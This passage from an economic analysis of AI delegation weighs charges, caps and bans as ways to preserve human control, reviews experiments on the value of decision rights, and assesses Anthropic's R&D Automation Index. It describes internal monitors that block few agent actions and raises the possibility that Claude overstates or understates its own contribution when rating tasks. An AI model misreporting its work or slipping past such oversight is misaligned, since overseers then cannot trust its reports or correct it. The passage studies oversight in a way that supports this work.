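| Cap that keeps control at 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Charge, with a cap at 45% | 45% | 60% | 7.26 | 7.26 |

The charge lets firms delegate more when AI turns out to be more useful, which is an advantage unless the extra delegation takes society past the point of no return. A penalty of just over 0.02 for crossing that point would be enough to make the cap better than the charge. Combining the charge with the cap keeps almost all the flexibility and avoids crossing that point. Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that such a combination must do at least as well as a charge or a cap alone, since each is a special case of it.

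Climate economists often favor a carbon tax because the damage comes from the stock of carbon dioxide built up over decades. As Weitzman explains, emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of that stock, so the benefit of avoiding one more ton hardly changes during that time. The argument is weaker for human control of AI. If control erodes at 5% a year, five years of AI at full speed would remove 22% of it, enough to take a society from apparent safety past a point of no return.

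A charge leads the firms that gain least from delegation to cut back most, while fixed quotas don't adjust for these differences. Weitzman shows that a price gains an advantage over quotas when many producers have costs that vary independently. Firms that buy AI from the same few suppliers do not fit this condition well, because a new model can make delegation more attractive to all of them at once. A cap can still allow for differences between firms if the government issues tradable permits.

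The proposed token tax resembles a charge on delegation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study a surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe the government ten cents on a bill of one dollar. The cloud companies that run the models would verify the token count. The authors want the tax to reduce several risks, including the gradual disempowerment of citizens.

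The token tax would have two weaknesses as a charge on lost control. First, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a bank that used AI to decide on loans might pay nothing, while a customer who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay. Second, the number of tokens is a poor measure of a decision's importance. A long poem uses far more tokens than a one-word refusal of a loan.

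Even a charge on the right activity can reduce welfare. In an example with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and people need both together. More AI in the device industry increases the supply of devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work then pays better for the AI agents in the software industry, so they divert less capacity. A charge on AI in the device industry would weaken this effect. A government would therefore need to know how industries affect each other before setting either different charges or a single charge for all of them.

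A ban requires less information. Weitzman observes that a price can be the wrong choice when measuring an activity on a continuous scale is expensive but a pass-or-fail test is cheap. Measuring how much control a court has lost would be difficult, but an inspector can check whether an AI system has authority to issue binding judgments. Bans on particular kinds of authority may therefore be practical even for a government that does not give control strict priority. The government could use charges or caps for the rest.

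## The parameters each approach needs

Each of the three approaches needs values for its parameters before an economist can use it to recommend how much AI to deploy. Some parameters, such as the erosion rate φ, describe the world, and better measurement could improve their estimates. Others, such as the control floor, reflect what people want.

| Approach | What people have to choose | What someone has to measure |
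|---|---|---|
| Control in utility | How control and consumption combine | Control weight ω, erosion rate φ, recovery rate r |
| Strict priority | When two plans count as equal in control, how to treat risk | Only whether φ is above zero |
| Priority with a floor or slack | Size of the floor or slack | φ and r |
| Hard constraint | Floor h_min, required probability of respecting it | Range of possible values of φ, r, how long control keeps falling after a halt |

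All the approaches also depend on the control share, which in turn depends on how much weight each decision gets. A modeler needs a value for φ to say how long AI should run, except under strict priority, which rules out AI whenever φ is above zero.

### What people pay to make a decision

The control weight ω is a preference, and economists have measured similar preferences in the laboratory. These preferences are hard to isolate because people usually have practical reasons for deciding things themselves. A man may manage his own savings because he enjoys being in charge, which belongs in ω, or because he believes he will do better than an adviser, which does not.

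In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the first motive using a task in which people's choices of project and effort affected both themselves and others. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes later experiments in France and Japan that tested whether people value control because they want power, independence from others, or self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued holding control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive.

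In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own estimates of the chances, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. The real participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

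An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), had 108 participants and describes the method in detail. Most participants first looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated how likely they and their partner each were to get it right. They then chose whether to receive 20 dollars if they answered correctly or 20 dollars if their partner did. Someone who gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55% gives up one dollar of expected earnings by betting on herself. On average, participants would give up between 0.62 and 1.19 dollars to bet on themselves, out of expected earnings of about eight dollars.

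The two ends of this range differ in how they treat people whose choices don't reveal an exact limit. Suppose a participant bets on herself when the chances are equal and on her partner when the partner is 20 percentage points more likely to succeed. Her limit could be anywhere in between. The higher estimate uses the midpoint, which counts her as paying two dollars for control even though she never knowingly gave up any money. Of the 45 people who value control under this method, 27 fit this pattern. The lower estimate assigns all 27 a value of zero.

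Owens and colleagues still regard their results as a lower bound, because participants could see their own estimates on the screen when they chose and may have felt foolish betting against those estimates. A separate group of 22 people, who wrote down no estimates, bet on themselves somewhat more often.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a different method to remove the practical reasons for deciding. In online experiments with 1,422 people, they looked for two lotteries that each participant liked equally, then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of letting someone else choose. The participant had no reason to prefer either lottery, so any payment was for the choosing itself.

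The average payment was 5% of the lotteries' value, but people differed widely. About 54% of participants would pay to choose, offering 14% on average, and another 27% would pay to avoid choosing, offering 9%. Payments were unrelated to participants' answers to standard psychological questionnaires about control and autonomy, so a modeler cannot use those questionnaires in place of measured payments.

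### When the delegate is a machine

Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which a coin toss replaced the other person. The average payment fell by half, so how much people pay to make a decision depends partly on who or what would otherwise make it.

Experiments with AI have found similar results. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants delegate hiring decisions and forecasts to an AI or a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Hüholt (2026) found the same preference for AI over a human delegate in a moral decision.

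These results suggest that the payments in the quiz experiment, where the alternative was another person, overstate what people would pay to keep a decision from an AI. However, participants may delegate easily to AI because they think of it as a tool they can stop using. They might not keep that attitude in a society where they could no longer stop.

Another experiment shows a strong wish to stay involved but doesn't measure how much people value that involvement. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, comment on their proposals or trade for them. About 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% preferred the AI that traded for them, although that was the only version that significantly raised the groups' total gains. Participants with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals and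 made more cautious trades instead. They may have wanted control, or they may have thought their own trades were better.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents in everyday life and work, reports that the median respondent would pay $8.99 a month for an agent that helps at work and $2 for one that gives emotional support. These are prices for help, and they provide little information about ω, because a manager who pays for an agent keeps her control if she can still reverse what it does.

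### Converting a payment into a weight

To use such payments in the worked example, suppose a person would permanently give up a share x of her consumption to have full control instead of none. With γ = 2, this share is ω/(1 + ω), as explained earlier, so the weight is

ω = x/(1 − x).

The table applies this formula to the experimental results and, for comparison, to a person who would give up half her consumption. The last column adds Jones's extinction hazard and subtracts a penalty for lost control, to avoid counting today's control twice.

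| Share x of consumption | Source of the figure | Control weight ω | Years of AI use | Control left | Years of AI use with a 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Average in Freundt and colleagues | 0.05 | 73 | 3% | 4.2 |
| 8% | Lower estimate in Owens and colleagues | 0.09 | 63 | 4% | 4.0 |
| 15% | Higher estimate in Owens and colleagues | 0.18 | 49 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 50% | Comparison | 1 | 13.9 | 50% | 0 |

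If AI is safe, the planner runs it for 49 years even at the highest experimental figure, leaving people with less than a tenth of their control. With a 1% extinction hazard, going from the lowest experimental figure to the highest shortens AI use by only about eight months, because the planner already stops AI early to limit the risk of extinction.

Even with a precise value of x, the plan would depend on the utility function. Someone who would give up 15% of her consumption has an ω of 0.18 at γ = 2 and 0.19 at γ = 3, but the planner runs AI for 49 years at γ = 2, 16 years at γ = 3, and forever under log utility. The experiments do not show which of these functions to use, because they involve small sums and people at their present level of wealth.

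### Private choices and collective control

The conversion treats life as a long series of choices like those in the laboratory. It assumes that each choice governs a small part of a person's consumption and that she would pay the same percentage to keep control of each one. This is a strong assumption, because someone who gives up control of one quiz bet still makes every other decision in her life. She might accept a dollar to give up control of one bet but refuse any sum to give up control of all her decisions permanently.

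The gap is probably wider for decisions that people make together. Suppose each of ten million voters would sell her vote for 50 dollars. A buyer could then buy control of the government for 500 million dollars, although hardly any of the sellers would accept 50 dollars to live without elections. Each voter puts a low price on her own vote because she expects elections to continue without it. The amount she would pay to keep one private decision, or even one vote, therefore doesn't show how much she would pay for everyone to keep theirs.

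The finding about self-reliance could mean that the experiments overstate the value of collective control. A citizen in a democracy relies on millions of other people and is often outvoted. If people mainly want to do things themselves, they may care little whether a distant parliament or machine sets the rules for building permits.

The payments to avoid choosing are also hard to interpret. A negative ω would mean that people are better off with no control at all. But a participant who pays someone else to pick a lottery has chosen to delegate and can choose differently next time. She may dislike making small choices and still want the power to take them back.

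A more direct study would ask people about the trade that the planner faces. Researchers could describe a safe and competent AI that permanently makes all major public decisions, and ask what rise in everyone's income would make that acceptable. They would have to vary both the income and the amount of control to learn how the two combine. People have never faced such a choice, so their answers might be unreliable, but they would concern the right kind of control, unlike the laboratory payments.

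### Evidence on the erosion rate

A modeler estimating φ could use a record of how decisions pass from people to AI over time. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published such a record for its own research. Its R&D Automation Index rates each task on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work.

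*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at that level would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

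It is tempting to read φ directly from these figures. Suppose every task has the same weight, people fully control everything that Claude does not lead, and AI was running at full speed throughout. If people have no control over the work Claude leads, the control share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, an erosion rate of 58% a year. But if supervisors can notice and reverse every mistake, people have lost nothing and φ is zero. The result depends almost entirely on how well supervision works:

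| Share of Claude-led work that people cannot effectively reverse | Implied erosion rate φ |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One-tenth | 5% |
| Half | 27% |
| All | 58% |

One of these rates matches the worked example by coincidence. A modeler cannot use the index to determine which row is right, because it measures who does the work and not whether the supervisor could correct it.

Anthropic has released some information on monitoring, but most of the monitoring is automated. Raj reports that an online monitor checks every agent action on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect, and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Researchers also see the results of tasks they give Claude, so the total number of human checks is higher than 50. Measuring how much control supervisors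 have would still require testing what they miss.

The ratings may also be wrong because Claude models produced them. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carries out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude may overstate or understate its own contribution, and two versions of Claude may make the same mistakes. Anthropic could check for these errors by having people, or another company's model, rate a random sample of the tasks.

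The task list dates from July 2026, but Anthropic compares August with February. If the February rating uses the same list, it leaves out any work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July. The index could therefore miss part of the change it is supposed to track.

Anthropic plans to publish further readings and to bring in outside evaluators. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, has already reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic cited in a February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. The review predates the index and does not assess it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes more broadly that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

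Even a perfect index for Anthropic would not give φ for a whole society, because Anthropic's staff build AI and probably hand over work sooner than judges or teachers do. If AI research accounted for 1% of all consequential decisions by weight, losing human control of all of it would lower h by only one percentage point. But a much higher weight could be reasonable, because decisions about the next generation of AI affect how much control people have everywhere else.

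More data on task shares would not be enough to distinguish φ from the deployment speed a, because φ appears in the equation of motion only multiplied by a. Claude's share of the work may have grown because Anthropic used AI more intensively (a higher a) or because each hour of use displaced more human decisions (a higher φ). To separate the two, a modeler would need an independent measure of AI use, such as computing power per employee.

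### How audits could measure erosion

Researchers could measure the loss of control more directly by planting errors in AI-assisted work, as in the earlier example of the minister with bad drafts. Suppose auditors plant 1,000 errors a year in the work of a group of benefit offices, and staff catch and correct 80% in the first year. Two years later, they will catch 72% if φ is 5%, or about 66% if φ is 10%. Chance would typically move the measured change by only about two percentage points, so auditors could tell the two rates apart.

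The auditors would also need to compare these offices with similar ones that use less AI, because staff might catch fewer errors for other reasons, such as budget cuts. They would have to repeat the audit in courts, hospitals and ministries, because a planner with a hard constraint needs to know how high φ might be as well as its average.

Audits also limit how finely a planner can apply a priority rule. With 1,000 planted errors for each plan, two plans with about 80% control must differ by roughly 3.5 percentage points before auditors can be confident which one leaves people more control. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 12,000 errors for each plan. A planner might therefore treat plans within 3.5 points of each other as equal in control. A planner who lets control fall 3.5 points below full control could use AI at full speed for about eight and a half months.

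Strict priority needs only the sign of φ, but that sign can be hard to determine. The planner must ban an AI system that lowers control by half a percentage point and may allow one that leaves control unchanged, yet the two will usually look the same in such an audit.

### Recovery and the point of no return

The recovery rate r is even harder to measure than φ if it is as low as the 2% in earlier examples. An office that stops using AI after losing a fifth of its control would go from 80% control to 80.4% in the first year and 83.6% after ten years. An audit with 1,000 planted errors could only just distinguish the ten-year gain from no recovery. A short trial can therefore detect fast recovery but can't distinguish slow recovery from none. The difference matters because, at a floor of 0.5, AI can continue at 40% of full speed if r is 2% but has to stop if r is zero.

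People can also influence r. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that preparations for recovery begin before a failure. A government that keeps paper records and trains staff to work without AI will recover faster than one that starts after a halt. A value of r measured in offices that made no preparations would therefore be a poor estimate for offices that did.

A falling control share does not by itself identify a point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same argument about the gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control it. The gap may widen while safeguards are still adequate, or stay constant in an arrangement that is already unsafe. Neither capability nor control capacity has an agreed scale, and no single gap size separates safe from unsafe in every case.

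It is more useful to look for what recovery requires. The same paper mentions effective decision rights, options for replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A tax authority could test all three by switching off its AI for a month every year. It would learn whether its staff can still assess tax returns, whether another system is available, and whether it can legally end its contract with the supplier. If it fails several years in a row despite trying to improve, it may be close to a point of no return.

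Researchers could compare many institutions to estimate the level of control at which recovery stops. Suppose offices with 90% of their control regain 16% of their losses a year, offices with 80% regain 12%, and offices with 70% regain 8%. If the trend continues, recovery stops at 50%, and researchers can estimate this without letting any office fall that far. But if recovery works equally well at every level above 50% and then suddenly stops, researchers can't find the threshold by comparing offices above it.

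Evidence from single institutions is also likely to overstate the ability of society as a whole to recover. A court that has lost its expertise can hire judges from other courts and send appeals to them, but not if all courts have lost their expertise together. The national point of no return could therefore lie at a higher control share than researchers observe in individual courts.

### Who should set the floor

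Setting a floor on human control requires both a factual estimate of the level below which recovery is impossible and a choice about how much risk to accept for the sake of growth. Suppose researchers conclude that this level lies somewhere between 30% and 50% control, with every value in that range equally likely. People who accept a 10% chance of setting the floor too low would choose 48%, while people who accept an even chance would choose 40%, even though they agree on the evidence.

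Others may support a floor for reasons unrelated to recovery, such as the view that people should always make at least half of the important decisions. The floor is then a political principle, like the rule that a government must hold elections even when it would win them.

A legislature that sets a floor on human control should state its reason, because the reason determines what evidence could justify changing the floor. If the legislature wants to avoid a point of no return, it should revise the floor as researchers learn more about recovery, and an AI company could argue for a lower floor by showing that its customers can go back to human decisions within weeks. If the legislature wants people to govern themselves at all times, that evidence doesn't justify a lower floor.
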